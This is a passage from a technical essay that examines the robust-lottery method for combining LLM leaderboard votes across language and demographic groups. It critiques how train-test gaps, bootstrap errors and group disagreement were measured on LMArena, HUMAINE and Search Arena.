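- The constraints on $\gamma_{jk}$ keep all the credits against one opponent inside a band of width $2\lambda_j$ centred on $\mu_j$.
- The constraint on $t$ limits the guarantee to the average credit minus ρ times the width of the band. It applies to every opponent, so the strongest one decides the result.

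At the optimum, the bottom of the band for the strongest opponent equals the worst group's margin. The top of the band is a cap, so any margin above it counts only up to that value. Lowering the cap slightly reduces the average capped margin in proportion to the weight of the groups above it, and reduces the penalty for the band's width in proportion to ρ. Lowering the cap therefore improves the objective as long as those groups together have less than ρ of the weight.

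This reproduces the results above. If the best group has more than ρ of the weight, the cap stays at that group's margin, and the result is the average minus ρ times the range. In the four-language example with ρ = 0.2, Chinese has only 6.9% of the weight, so the cap drops past the Chinese margin of 0.20 and stops at the English margin of 0.05. The average credit is then 0.026 and the charge is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030, so the result is again −0.004.

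With 23 models and four groups, the program has only 162 variables, so an ordinary solver handles it easily. The program can also include further linear constraints. For example, Khalaf and colleagues cap the expected price per million input tokens to find the best robust lottery for a given budget.

### When the observed English share is 10 points too high

The two-language example shows how the radius can help and how it can go too far. Suppose English prompts make up 55% of the fitting votes but 45% of the votes in the population, and the margins within each language are exact. (A random sample of 100 votes would contain 55 or more English ones about 3% of the time. With tens of thousands of votes, an error of this size would almost certainly mean that the population had changed.)

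At ρ = 0, the mixture is model 1 alone. It scores 50% at the observed weights and 47% at the true weights, where model 3 beats it by 0.06.

At ρ = 0.1 the adversary can set the English share anywhere from 45% to 65%. Model 1 alone would then have a worst margin of −0.06. Moving probability $x$ from model 1 to model 2 helps against model 3, because model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6 in both languages. But it also gives model 1 something to beat. The two margins that matter are

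$$-0.6x \ \text{ against model 1}, \qquad -0.06(1-x) + 0.6x \ \text{ against model 3 at 45\% English}.$$

The lower of the two margins is highest when they are equal, at $x = 0.06/1.26 \approx 0.048$. Both margins are then −0.029, and the guaranteed win rate is 48.6%.

Model 3 gets no probability, even though Spanish voters prefer it to model 1, because it is a poor hedge. Moving a unit of probability from model 1 to model 3 raises the worst margin against model 3 by only 0.06, since model 3 ties with itself, and lowers the margin against model 1 by 0.18 when the English share is 65%. Moving the unit to model 2 instead raises the first margin by 0.66 and lowers the second by 0.60.

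The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other radii. The mixtures list the probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 in percent, and the scores are worst-opponent win rates.

| Radius ρ | Mixture | Score at 55% English (observed) | Score at 45% English (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| 0.05 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.2 / 4.8 / 0 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
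| 0.2 | 87.0 / 13.0 / 0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| 0.3 | 80.0 / 20.0 / 0 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 0.55 to 1 | 66.7 / 33.3 / 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The two scores differ by 3 points at ρ = 0 and are equal from ρ = 0.1 upwards. They are equal there because model 1 is the strongest opponent at both sets of weights, and it gains only from the mixture's probability on model 2. Voters in both languages prefer model 1 to model 2 by the same margin, 0.6, so the English share does not affect the score.

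As the radius grows, the gap stays at zero while the mixture gets steadily worse. At ρ = 0.1, the robust lottery scores 1.6 points more than model 1 alone at the true weights. Above about ρ = 0.16 it scores less than model 1 alone, and at ρ = 1 it scores 7 points less. An analyst therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether a radius helps or does harm.

Even the best radius recovers only part of the loss. Someone who knew the true weights could use the maximal lottery for them, about 47.6% model 1, 4.8% model 2 and 47.6% model 3, and score 50%. The robust lottery at ρ = 0.1 scores 1.4 points less because it also has to guard against an English share of 65%. If the observed share of 55% had been right, hedging would have lowered the score by 1.4 points with no benefit. The example also favors the method by setting the radius equal to the actual error, which an analyst wouldn't know.

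The robustness radius ρ doesn't change the mixture until it exceeds 0.05, because model 1 never trails a rival while the English share is at least 50%. The mixture stops changing once ρ reaches 0.55, when the adversary can move all the English weight to Spanish.

### Formal properties

The flat start of the table follows from a general theorem. If one model has a margin of at least zero against every rival under all weights in the ambiguity set, then giving that model probability 1 is a robust lottery. It is the only robust lottery if, for each rival, the model is strictly ahead under some weights in the set. So a model that doesn't trail any rival in any group's votes gets all the probability at every radius, unless it ties a rival exactly in every group. When the fitting votes contain such a model, changing ρ has no effect on the mixture or the gap, even if the model is unbeaten partly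 by luck.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that a model gets no probability if another model has a strictly better margin against every opponent, throughout the ambiguity set. They also prove that if a company enters extra versions of a model that do no better than the original against any opponent, the probabilities of all other companies' models stay the same. However, this theorem applies to the margins in the tables, which contain noise. In a finite sample, a copy identical to the original will usually look slightly better against some opponents, and the theorem's condition then fails.

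Brandl and colleagues singled out the maximal lottery partly by requiring that a mixture acceptable to two electorates also be acceptable to their union. Robust lotteries can violate this requirement. Khalaf and colleagues give a counterexample with three models and two ambiguity sets. Half model 2 and half model 3 is a robust lottery for each set, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%. When the two sets are combined in equal parts, that mixture still guarantees only 25%, while one-third model 2 and two-thirds model 3 guarantees 33%. The best mixture can change because merging the populations can change the worst-case matrix.

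The last result concerns the number of models in the mixture. For $m$ models, $K$ groups and a radius no larger than the smallest group's share, some mixture comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value while using at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(4m),\ \frac{32\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(8mK)\right\}$$

models. The proof draws models at random from the optimal mixture and gives each draw equal probability. With enough draws, the new mixture probably has nearly the same margins as the old one. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* uses the same idea for zero-sum games in general, where the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the opponent has.

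The bound is useful only for very large games. With 23 models, its limit on the mixture's size is at least 36 models even at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is a loss of 50 points in win rate. It guarantees a mixture that is within 5 points of the best and leaves out at least one model only when the leaderboard has more than 8,000 models. The theorem therefore can't explain why the Arena mixture at ρ = 1 has only four models.

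## How should the votes be split and resampled?

Analysts use held-out votes to try to measure how much a given radius helps on a real leaderboard. The answer depends on which votes they hold out and how they estimate the error in the result.

### Four ways to hold out votes

Each way of splitting the votes imitates a different future.

| Held-out votes | Future that the test imitates |
|---|---|
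| Single votes, chosen at random | More votes from the same people in the same period |
| All votes by some people, or on some prompts | New people or new prompts in the same period |
| All votes after a certain date | Next season's voters, prompts and habits |
| All votes from one group | A group that is missing from the fitting data |

The random split that Khalaf and colleagues use is the easiest of these tests to pass, because one person's votes can end up in both parts. If a frequent visitor always prefers the longer answer, this raises the margins of wordy models in both the fitting votes and the held-out votes, so a mixture fitted partly to this visitor's taste also does well in the test. Holding out all of a person's votes together would prevent this, but votes in the Arena release are anonymous, and prompt language is the only group label that Khalaf and colleagues could use. An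 analyst could still hold out all votes on the same prompt, which matters if many visitors paste in the same riddle.

The votes cover the 100 days from April 17 to July 25, 2025. Holding out the last 20 days would test the mixture against changes in the voters as well as sampling noise. Comparing the gap from this split with the gap from a random split of the same size would give a rough estimate of how much those changes matter. However, there is only one final period, so the analyst can't reshuffle the votes to average out chance, as they could with a random split. The analyst can instead try several cutoff dates and fit to the votes before each one, but early cutoffs leave fewer votes for fitting and exclude models released later.

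Holding out a whole language is the harshest test. It also shows a limit of the robustness radius. The adversary can only move weight between groups in the fitting data, so even ρ = 1 guarantees nothing for a missing group. Scores for different languages aren't directly comparable, because small groups have noisier margins. For example, a model that truly ties with two rivals and easily beats the rest, as in the earlier calculation, has a true worst-opponent win rate of 50% in both languages. Its measured rate would average about 47% on the English votes (103 per pair) and about 39% on the Chinese votes (10 per pair).

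### Why an 80/20 split exaggerates the gap

The result of any single split depends partly on chance, so analysts usually average over many splits. They can draw a new random split each time, or they can use *k*-fold cross-validation, which divides the votes into *k* equal parts and tests on each part in turn after fitting to the others. Both methods reduce the effect of chance in the split, but they reuse the same votes. Two random 80% fitting parts have about 80% of their votes in common, so 200 splits provide far less evidence than 200 independent experiments would.

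Averaging also doesn't remove the test shortfall, which is the part of the gap that comes from looking for the strongest opponent on noisy test votes. Using more folds makes the shortfall larger because each test part has fewer votes, even though more folds are better in most prediction problems, where each fit benefits from using more of the data. With 147 votes per pair, the model that ties with two rivals would average 46.0% with two folds, 43.7% with five and 41.1% with ten.

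Cross-validation allows a partial remedy. The analyst averages the held-out margins against each opponent over all the folds, then picks the strongest opponent, the one with the lowest average margin. Each average uses all 147 votes, so the measured score in the example rises to 47.2%. The drawback is that all *k* mixtures are compared with the same opponent, which is a more lenient test than comparing each mixture with its own strongest opponent.

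To measure the gap, the analyst can compute the fitting score on a random subset of the fitting votes that is as large as the test part. A mixture chosen in advance then has an average gap of zero. For two equally good models with 117 fitting votes and 29 test votes, this lowers the average gap from 3.7 points to 1.8. The remaining 1.8 points arise because the winning model did better on the fitting votes by chance, and the subset is drawn from those votes.

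Another remedy is to choose the opponent before the test. This takes three sets of votes: one to fit the mixture, one to find its strongest rival, and one to measure its win rate against that rival. The fitting votes are a poor place to look for the rival, because a maximal lottery ties there with every model it contains. The final measurement doesn't take a minimum over opponents, so it is right on average for the chosen rival. If another rival is stronger, the result is too high on average as an estimate of the worst-opponent win rate. The usual held-out score is too low on average, so the true score lies between the averages of the two.

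Analysts can also run the same splits on a baseline mixture that was not fitted to these votes. Any average gap for the baseline comes from the test itself. In the earlier example, a single model chosen in advance had a gap of about 3 points for this reason. The baseline should have about as many close rivals as the fitted mixture. An equal mixture of all 23 models would be a bad choice because it probably loses clearly to the best model, so its strongest opponent is rarely in doubt and its gap is close to zero. A mixture fitted to an older, separate set of votes would be a fairer comparison.

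### The bootstrap standard error

A score from one set of votes needs an estimate of how much it would change with another set. The bootstrap provides one in four steps:

1. From a data set of *N* votes, draw *N* votes with replacement, so that some votes appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on this sample, including the fitting of the mixture.
3. Record the result.
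4. Do this *B* times, for example 200, and compute the standard deviation of the *B* results.

This standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error. It estimates how much the result would vary if the analyst collected *N* new votes each time.

Dividing the standard error by $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of replicates, gives the simulation error, which measures how far the average over $B$ replicates is likely to be from the average over infinitely many. An analyst can make the simulation error as small as they like by running more replicates, without collecting any new votes. With 200 replicates, it is about 14 times smaller than the standard error.

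Published error bars can show either simulation error or the spread across replicates. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the 500 tasks of a software-repair benchmark in half 200 times. On average, the top model scored 1.96 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half, with an error of 0.24. They explain that 0.24 is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{200}$ and measures simulation precision for a fixed set of tasks. The results of single splits therefore had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Khalaf and colleagues plot averages "with standard errors (200 samples)" and don't specify which kind. If an error bar of 0.2 points showed simulation error, the standard deviation across replicates would be nearly 3 points.

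To compare two radii, an analyst should fit and score both mixtures in the same replicate and record the difference. Both scores depend on which votes were drawn, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this shared variation. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and the correlation between them is 0.9. The difference has a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 if each radius had separate replicates. Two radii can therefore differ clearly even when their error bars overlap. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the same pairing in a variant of the bootstrap that gives each test item a random weight instead of redrawing the items, with the same weight for every system they compare.

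Step 1 assumes that the votes are independent, which they are not if some people vote many times. If each person casts five votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average vote is 1.8 times what it would be with independent votes. A bootstrap that draws single votes would then make the standard error about a quarter too small. Drawing people instead, and including all the votes of each person drawn, corrects this. It again requires knowing who cast which vote.

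### Resampling before the split lets votes leak

If an analyst resamples the votes first and splits them afterwards, copies of the same vote can land in both parts. Consider one vote in the test part. Each draw in the fitting part misses it with probability $1 - 1/N$, and there are $0.8N$ such draws, so the chance that at least one of them is a copy is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{0.8N} \approx 1 - e^{-0.8} \approx 0.55.$$

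About 55% of the test draws thus have a copy among the votes used for fitting, and the test is no longer independent.

Splitting first and resampling within each part prevents the leak, but resampling the test votes adds about as much sampling noise as they already contain. The extra noise makes the strongest opponent look stronger. The next table gives the average gap for two equally good models with 147 votes between them and an 80/20 split, under the normal approximation used earlier.

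| Procedure | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Split, with no resampling | 3.7 |
| Resample, then split | 2.9 |
| Split, then resample each part | 5.2 |

The quality lost by choosing the wrong model is zero in every row. It is therefore better to estimate the gap from plain repeated splits and use the bootstrap only for its standard error. An analyst who wants to resample first can avoid the leak either by putting all copies of a vote in the same part or by testing on the votes that the bootstrap sample missed, about 37% of the total.

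Khalaf and colleagues report using an 80/20 split and 200 bootstrap samples, but they don't say whether they split the votes before or after resampling. Their average gap could therefore be smaller or larger than it would have been with splits alone.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

The bootstrap uses the observed votes as a stand-in for the population. That works well for estimating averages but can fail for estimating how often each model would win. Suppose two models tie in the population. Across repeated samples from the population, each would win half the time. But in the analyst's one sample, one model is probably ahead by luck, and the bootstrap samples are drawn from that sample, so they tend to favor the same model. On average, the observed leader wins again in 75% of them. More votes don't help, because the lucky lead and the noise in the bootstrap samples shrink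 at the same rate.

The *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap draws only *m* of the *N* votes each time. The smaller samples are noisier, but the lead they inherit from the full data stays the same size, so it matters less. With *m* equal to a tenth of *N*, the observed leader wins again about 60% of the time, which is closer to the correct 50%. The analyst then multiplies the estimated bias by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because chance has a larger effect in a sample of *m* votes than in the full data.

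Xu and colleagues use this method to correct leaderboards for the winner's curse. Their data are models' scores on benchmark tasks, not human votes. They draw whole tasks, so that every model is scored on the same ones, and rank the models again on each sample. The correction for first place is the average amount by which the score of a sample's winner exceeds that model's score in the full data, multiplied by $\sqrt{m/N}$. They set $m = N^{0.9}$, which gives samples of 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. On the software-repair benchmark, drawing whole code repositories instead of single tasks changed the first-place correction only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

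To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half the tasks and scored them on the other half, with 200 splits per benchmark. For the top model, the average difference between the two halves was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. A model's score in this test is a simple average with no minimum, so the second half gives an unbiased reference. The correction did less well on some of the small benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it only reduced the error from 7.8 points to 3.2, and on a set of airline customer-service tasks it overcorrected, changing the error from +4.4 points to −1.6.

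They also simulated 100 benchmarks with known true scores and compared several corrections of the winner's score. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Correction | Remaining bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

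The ordinary bootstrap removed about two thirds of the bias, close to the average of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, that theory predicts for two tied options. Sample splitting, which measures the error on many half-splits and scales it down to the full number of tasks, left almost no bias. However, its correction varied more from one simulated benchmark to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points against 0.29 for the bootstrap, so its typical error was slightly higher. I would give little weight to the ranking between these methods, since any of them is much better than no correction.

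There is no general rule for choosing *m*. In further simulations by Xu and colleagues, $N^{0.9}$ was within 8% of the most accurate choice unless all the models were tied. With 100 tied models, its error was about 50% higher than the best choice's, and much smaller samples worked better. When the models really differ, however, small samples obscure real leads as well as lucky ones. Even $N^{0.9}$ can correct too much. For two models 10 points apart, the true bias was under 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

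Applying this method to votes would take some care. A benchmark task scores every model, while a vote compares only two, so drawing fewer votes leaves fewer for each pair. For the 37,109 Arena votes, a resample of size $N^{0.9}$ would contain about 13,000 votes, or about 51 per pair overall and between three and four per pair in Chinese. Adding one imaginary vote for each model in a pair would then shrink the Chinese margins by more than a third, compared with about a sixth in the full data, so the analyst would have to reduce the smoothing too. The theorem behind the method also covers only rankings of average scores, so mixtures fitted by a linear program would need their own proof or simulation.

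### Solutions that jump

The jumps in fitted mixtures described earlier also cause problems for the bootstrap. *Limit Laws for Empirical Optimal Solutions in Stochastic Linear Programs* (2020) studies such jumps in general. A linear program that has an optimum reaches it at one of a finite number of corner points. Noise can move the solution from one corner to another, so the smoothness conditions behind the usual error formulas fail.

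In the two-language example, suppose 75% of the bootstrap replicates give model 1 alone and 25% give about 48% model 1, 3% model 2 and 48% model 3. The average is about 87% model 1, 1% model 2 and 12% model 3, a mixture that no replicate produced. The standard error of model 1's probability is about 22 points, which wrongly suggests a smooth spread around 87%. A list of the mixtures that occurred, with their frequencies, would be more informative. Win rates are easier to summarise because they barely change when the mixture jumps.

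Replacing the solution with a smoother estimate can make the ordinary bootstrap valid again. *Beyond entropic regularization* (2025) proves this for a bias-corrected estimate of a linear program's solution. The proof covers noise in the constants of the constraints, but votes affect the coefficients that multiply the probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach to choosing between prompts for a language model. They freeze a shortlist of prompts produced by an automatic search. They then repeatedly split a separate set of test items, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted combination. Prompts that score higher get more weight, but no prompt gets all of it. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, the confidence intervals contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with these smooth weights,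 but only 89.8% of the time when the best prompt got all the weight.

The smooth rule also changes what the analyst is measuring. On mathematics and law questions, with eleven models and two search methods, picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average. The smooth method stayed within 0.2 points. But the reference value assumes the smooth rule, which at the setting used would give two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. Part of the excess is therefore the real advantage of using the best prompt over a nearly equal blend. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can reflect the rule as well as estimation error.

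### Stable results can still be wrong

A small bootstrap standard error shows that a result is stable, but a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time. Bastani and colleagues prove that a predictive model can be accurate, stable and of the right mathematical form and still predict gains that don't exist, even with separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy.

In their example, a personal trait helps refugees find work equally in two cities, A and B. Nearly all the refugees in the data went to city B, so there is little evidence on whether the trait also helps in city A. Ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small, splits the effect evenly between a general benefit and a benefit specific to B. Assignments based on the fitted model therefore send people with high values of the trait to B and the others to A. If an increase of one standard deviation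 in the trait improves the outcome by *b*, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2*b* from these assignments, but the true gain is zero. New samples of the same kind produce nearly the same error, so neither a bootstrap nor a second model fitted to separate data reveals it.

Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 evaluated decisions with a fitted model. In 35 of those, the same model had also produced the decisions, while the others generally re-estimated a model of the same type. Of the 53 papers, 25 defended the practice by citing accuracy and 19 by citing stability.

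A mixture that always gives all 23 models equal probability would be identical in every bootstrap sample, however badly it lost to the best model. Smoothing the test counts can also create a stable error, because it moves every margin towards zero in every replicate and makes a losing mixture look closer to 50% than it is. Smoothing is therefore safer in the fitting than in the test.

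## How large was the gap in real votes?

The train–test gap on LMArena votes fell from about 6 percentage points at ρ = 0 to about 2 at ρ = 1. Khalaf and colleagues report that the gap also shrank on other leaderboards, but they give exact sizes only for LMArena.

For each leaderboard, they fitted robust lotteries at a series of radii from 0 to 1, using the 80/20 split and 200 bootstrap samples described earlier. They smoothed all the human votes with a constant of 1. Both win rates used to calculate the gap are for the whole population, although the method optimises for the worst permitted group weights.

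### Where the votes came from

The 37,109 LMArena votes described earlier cover 23 models. English prompts account for 26,172 of the votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565. Partway through the collection period, on May 27, the site launched an interface that lets visitors keep asking questions after they vote (LMArena, 2025). Two new models then answer, and both receive the previous winning answer as context.

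About 30% of the released votes are follow-ups of this kind, and one session had 118 votes. A random split puts votes from such a session in both the fitting and held-out sets, so the two sets share some voters and topics. The voters are anonymous, but the release gives every session an ID, so an analyst could keep each session in one set. LMArena also found that counting follow-ups lowers the scores of all Gemini models, including the leading model. Khalaf and colleagues don't say whether they kept the follow-ups.

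HUMAINE uses paid participants in the US and UK, recruited through the research company Prolific. Each participant talks to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and picks an overall winner (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Khalaf and colleagues started from 174,000 HUMAINE votes on 33 models and kept 15 models. They grouped the votes by ethnicity (14,266 White, 4,134 Black, 3,359 Asian and 1,392 Mixed) and separately by politics (3,740 Democrat, 3,594 Labour, 2,998 Republican and 2,826 Independent).

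The votes could also have been grouped by age, where disagreement is larger. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The 15 models also exclude DeepSeek V3, which came second in the HUMAINE ranking, and Magistral Medium, which was in the close group just behind it. With fewer close rivals at the top, the gap should be smaller.

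The HUMAINE votes also seem not to be independent, because Khalaf and colleagues probably counted several judgments from each conversation. At five judgments per conversation, 174,000 votes would come from about 35,000 conversations. The 15 models make up 105 of the 528 possible pairs, so they should account for roughly 7,000 conversations. This estimate is rough because HUMAINE's pairing algorithm favors close contests, but the 23,151 votes in the ethnic groups are far too many for one vote per conversation. A random split would put some judgments of a conversation in the fitting part and others in the test part, which would make the gap smaller than it would be on new conversations.

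Search Arena is a version of LMArena for models that search the web. The release has about 24,000 votes on 13 models, from March 18 to May 8, 2025. Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by prompt language (12,849 English, 2,604 Russian, 1,150 Chinese and 637 German) and by what the user wanted (4,269 factual lookup, 3,931 information synthesis, 2,441 recommendation and 2,348 analysis).

The February 2026 version of the study adds the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has no human votes. Instead, a model gets a vote over another when it answers a benchmark question correctly and the other doesn't. The groups are five benchmarks, with 226,540 votes from MMLU, 100,061 from ARC, 47,767 from MedMCQA, 41,227 from WinoGrande and 19,303 from CommonsenseQA. These counts exaggerate the amount of evidence, because one question that five models get right and five get wrong produces 25 votes.

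Votes made this way also can't form a cycle within a benchmark, if every model answers the same questions. Let $R_i$ be the number of questions that model $i$ answers correctly. Questions that both models get right cancel out, so

$$w_{ij} - w_{ji} = R_i - R_j.$$

On each Open LLM benchmark, the more accurate of two models always wins, so the maximal lottery always picks the most accurate model, barring ties. A mixture can be useful only because different models are best on different benchmarks. Open LLM can therefore test how the method handles different tasks, but it contains none of the disagreement between people that motivates the method.

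### The gap on each leaderboard

The next table lists the datasets with human votes. The last column gives the lowest and highest values marked on the scale of each gap plot. The HUMAINE values are based on the assumption that its two gap plots are in the same order as the study's other pairs of plots, with ethnicity first.

| Dataset and groups | Votes | Votes per pair | Votes per pair in the smallest group | Scale of the gap plot (points) |
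|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, language | 37,109 | 147 | 10 (Chinese) | 2 to 6 |
| HUMAINE, ethnicity | 23,151 | 220 | 13 (Mixed) | 0 to 3.5 |
| HUMAINE, politics | 13,158 | 125 | 27 (Independent) | 0 to 5 |
| Search Arena, language | 17,240 | 221 | 8 (German) | 1 to 8 |
| Search Arena, intent | 12,989 | 167 | 30 (Analysis) | 2 to 6 |

On LMArena, the ends of the plot's scale match the two numbers in the text. If the other plots fill their scales the same way, the gap at ρ = 0 was between 3 and 8 points on every dataset with human votes, and it fell by several points as the radius grew. For Open LLM, the study reports a smaller gap at larger radii but does not give its size.

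Sampling noise can explain some of the differences between datasets. The political grouping of HUMAINE has fewer votes per pair than the ethnic one, and noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. A gap of 3.5 points with 220 votes per pair would become about 4.6 points with 125, close to the 5 on the scale. But Search Arena shows the opposite pattern, with more votes per pair in the language grouping and apparently a larger gap.

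The number of close rivals probably matters as much as the number of votes. HUMAINE's ethnic grouping and Search Arena's language grouping both have about 44 test votes per pair. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations, a model that truly ties with one rival would lose 3.0 points to test noise alone, compared with 5.1 for two rivals and 8.8 for five. Search Arena's 13 models include many that are closely related, such as five versions of Perplexity's Sonar and four of GPT-4o, so it could easily have more ties near the top than HUMAINE.

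### What each language gained and lost

The robustness radius ρ is meant to protect groups, and Khalaf and colleagues report that it did so on held-out votes. Across the leaderboards, a larger ρ raised the win rate of the worst-off group and modestly lowered that of the best-off. None of the win rates is high. On LMArena, the plot of held-out win rates for the whole population and for each language has a scale from 30% to 44%.

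Their January 2026 draft gives exact figures for LMArena, calculated without holding out any votes. The table below compares the plain maximal lottery, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, with the four-model mixture given earlier for ρ = 1.

| Prompt language | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Mixture at ρ = 1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% | −3.5 |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% | −3.9 |
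| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% | +15.4 |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% | +10.6 |

Three languages have exactly the same score under the mixture because, at ρ = 1, the optimisation raises the lowest score until any further gain for one of the lowest groups would push another below that level.

The languages that gain have far fewer votes than the ones that lose. English and Polish prompts make up 84% of the votes, and the average of the four scores, weighted by votes, falls from 45.6% to 44.9%. That is a small loss for someone who cares mainly about the typical user, and someone who needs a service to work in Russian might think the gain there is well worth it.

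The gains may be partly illusory, though. The scores come from the same votes used to fit the mixture, and the optimisation chose the mixture to make the lowest score as high as possible. The low starting scores also depend on very few votes. When a mixture is a single model, its worst-opponent win rate in a language is its record against one rival. Russian prompts have about 14 votes per pair, so the Russian score of 28.6% could be 4 wins out of 14. A model evenly matched with a rival would win four or fewer of 14 votes about 9% of the time. With five evenly matched rivals, the chance that at least one looks that strong is about 38%.

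Even the English result is close. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 48.7% matches 56 wins in 115 English votes against OpenAI's o4 Mini. If two voters had switched from o4 Mini to Gemini, Gemini would have won 58–57.

Khalaf and colleagues also fitted a separate maximal lottery to each language, and the results barely resemble one another:

- English: 74.8% Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.4% o4 Mini and 4.9% DeepSeek R1.
- Polish: OpenAI's o3 alone.
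- Russian: seven models, led by DeepSeek R1 with 30.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets only 2.9%.
- Chinese: five models, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 44.6%.

They present this as evidence that the groups want different things. It could also be noise, since the two languages with the fewest votes have the most complicated mixtures. When several models are about equally good, often no model beats all the others in a small sample, so the lottery has to mix models.

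The robust mixture seems to depend on the sample. When computed from all the votes, it includes Claude Opus 4 and leaves out o3. In the averages over 200 bootstrap samples, however, o3 is one of the models that gain probability as ρ rises, and Claude Opus 4 is not among the seven models in the plot. The plain lottery (ρ = 0) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% on the full data but a lower average probability across the bootstrap samples, because other models win in some of them. I therefore wouldn't read much into the exact percentages in any of these mixtures.

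### Do the languages really disagree?

Khalaf and colleagues measure disagreement over each pair of models by its reversal rate, which is the probability that two groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, prefer different models. The five most disputed pairs on LMArena have rates of 42% to 47%.

| Models | Languages preferring the first | Languages preferring the second | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
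| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental), Gemma 3 | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
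| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

These rates say less than they seem to. Let $s$ be the share of a pair's votes that comes from languages preferring the first model. All five published figures equal $2s(1-s)$, which is the chance of drawing one language from each side when the same language can come up twice. For the first pair, $s$ is 32/86 and the result is 46.7%. (The formula printed in the study requires two different groups, which would give 85%.)

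So the rate depends only on how the votes divide between the two camps and can never exceed 50%. A 3–2 result in Chinese counts as a preference, just like a 5–0 result. Khalaf and colleagues don't give the margins within each language for these pairs, so a reader can't tell which preferences are clear.

The largest reported disagreements typically set English against the other languages. English supplies more than half of the votes for all five pairs, so the most even division possible is English on one side and every other language on the other. Ranking pairs by $2s(1-s)$ will put pairs that divide this way at the top whether or not English speakers have unusual tastes.

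Chance alone would also produce many reversals. If two models are equally good in every language, each language's majority is a coin toss, ignoring exact ties. The four languages would then disagree in some way seven times out of eight, and English alone would disagree with the other three one time in eight. With 253 pairs to search, a few such cases are unsurprising. Some of the disagreements may well be real, but showing that would require comparing the number of reversals with the number expected by chance, or checking that the same reversals appear in held-out votes.

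### What the study leaves unstated

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the study. In the conference abstract, Khalaf and colleagues report better guarantees for groups but don't mention the train–test gap. Their January draft links to a code repository, where readers should be able to find answers to several questions that the text doesn't address.

The most important uncertainty is what "win rate" means in the gap plot, because the study doesn't include a formula for it. It is almost certainly the worst-opponent win rate. The study gives 50% as the maximum possible guarantee, and its plots of win rates on the fitting votes for HUMAINE and Search Arena stop at 50%. An average win rate can exceed 50%, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's must on the pooled LMArena votes, where it beats every other model. A gap in average win rates would mean something different, because the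 test shortfall doesn't affect averages.

If the measure is the worst-opponent win rate, they don't say where they looked for the strongest opponent. Searching again in the held-out votes creates the test shortfall, while keeping the opponent found in the fitting votes avoids it. They also don't say whether they resampled the votes before or after splitting them, an issue discussed earlier.

It is also unclear how the smoothing was applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's English score is 48.70%, which matches 56 out of 115. Adding one imaginary vote to each side would make it 57 out of 117, or 48.72%. Either the group scores leave out the smoothing, or the published counts already include the imaginary votes. If the counts include them, only three of the five Chinese votes between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 would be real.

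## Does a smaller gap mean a better mixture?

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better mixture, as the two-language example showed. Khalaf and colleagues interpret the gap's drop from 6 points to 2 on LMArena as a sign that robustness "regularizes the learned mixture". Regularising a method means making it fit its data less closely so that it does better on new data. A smaller gap is evidence that the mixture fits its data less closely, but not that it does better on new data.

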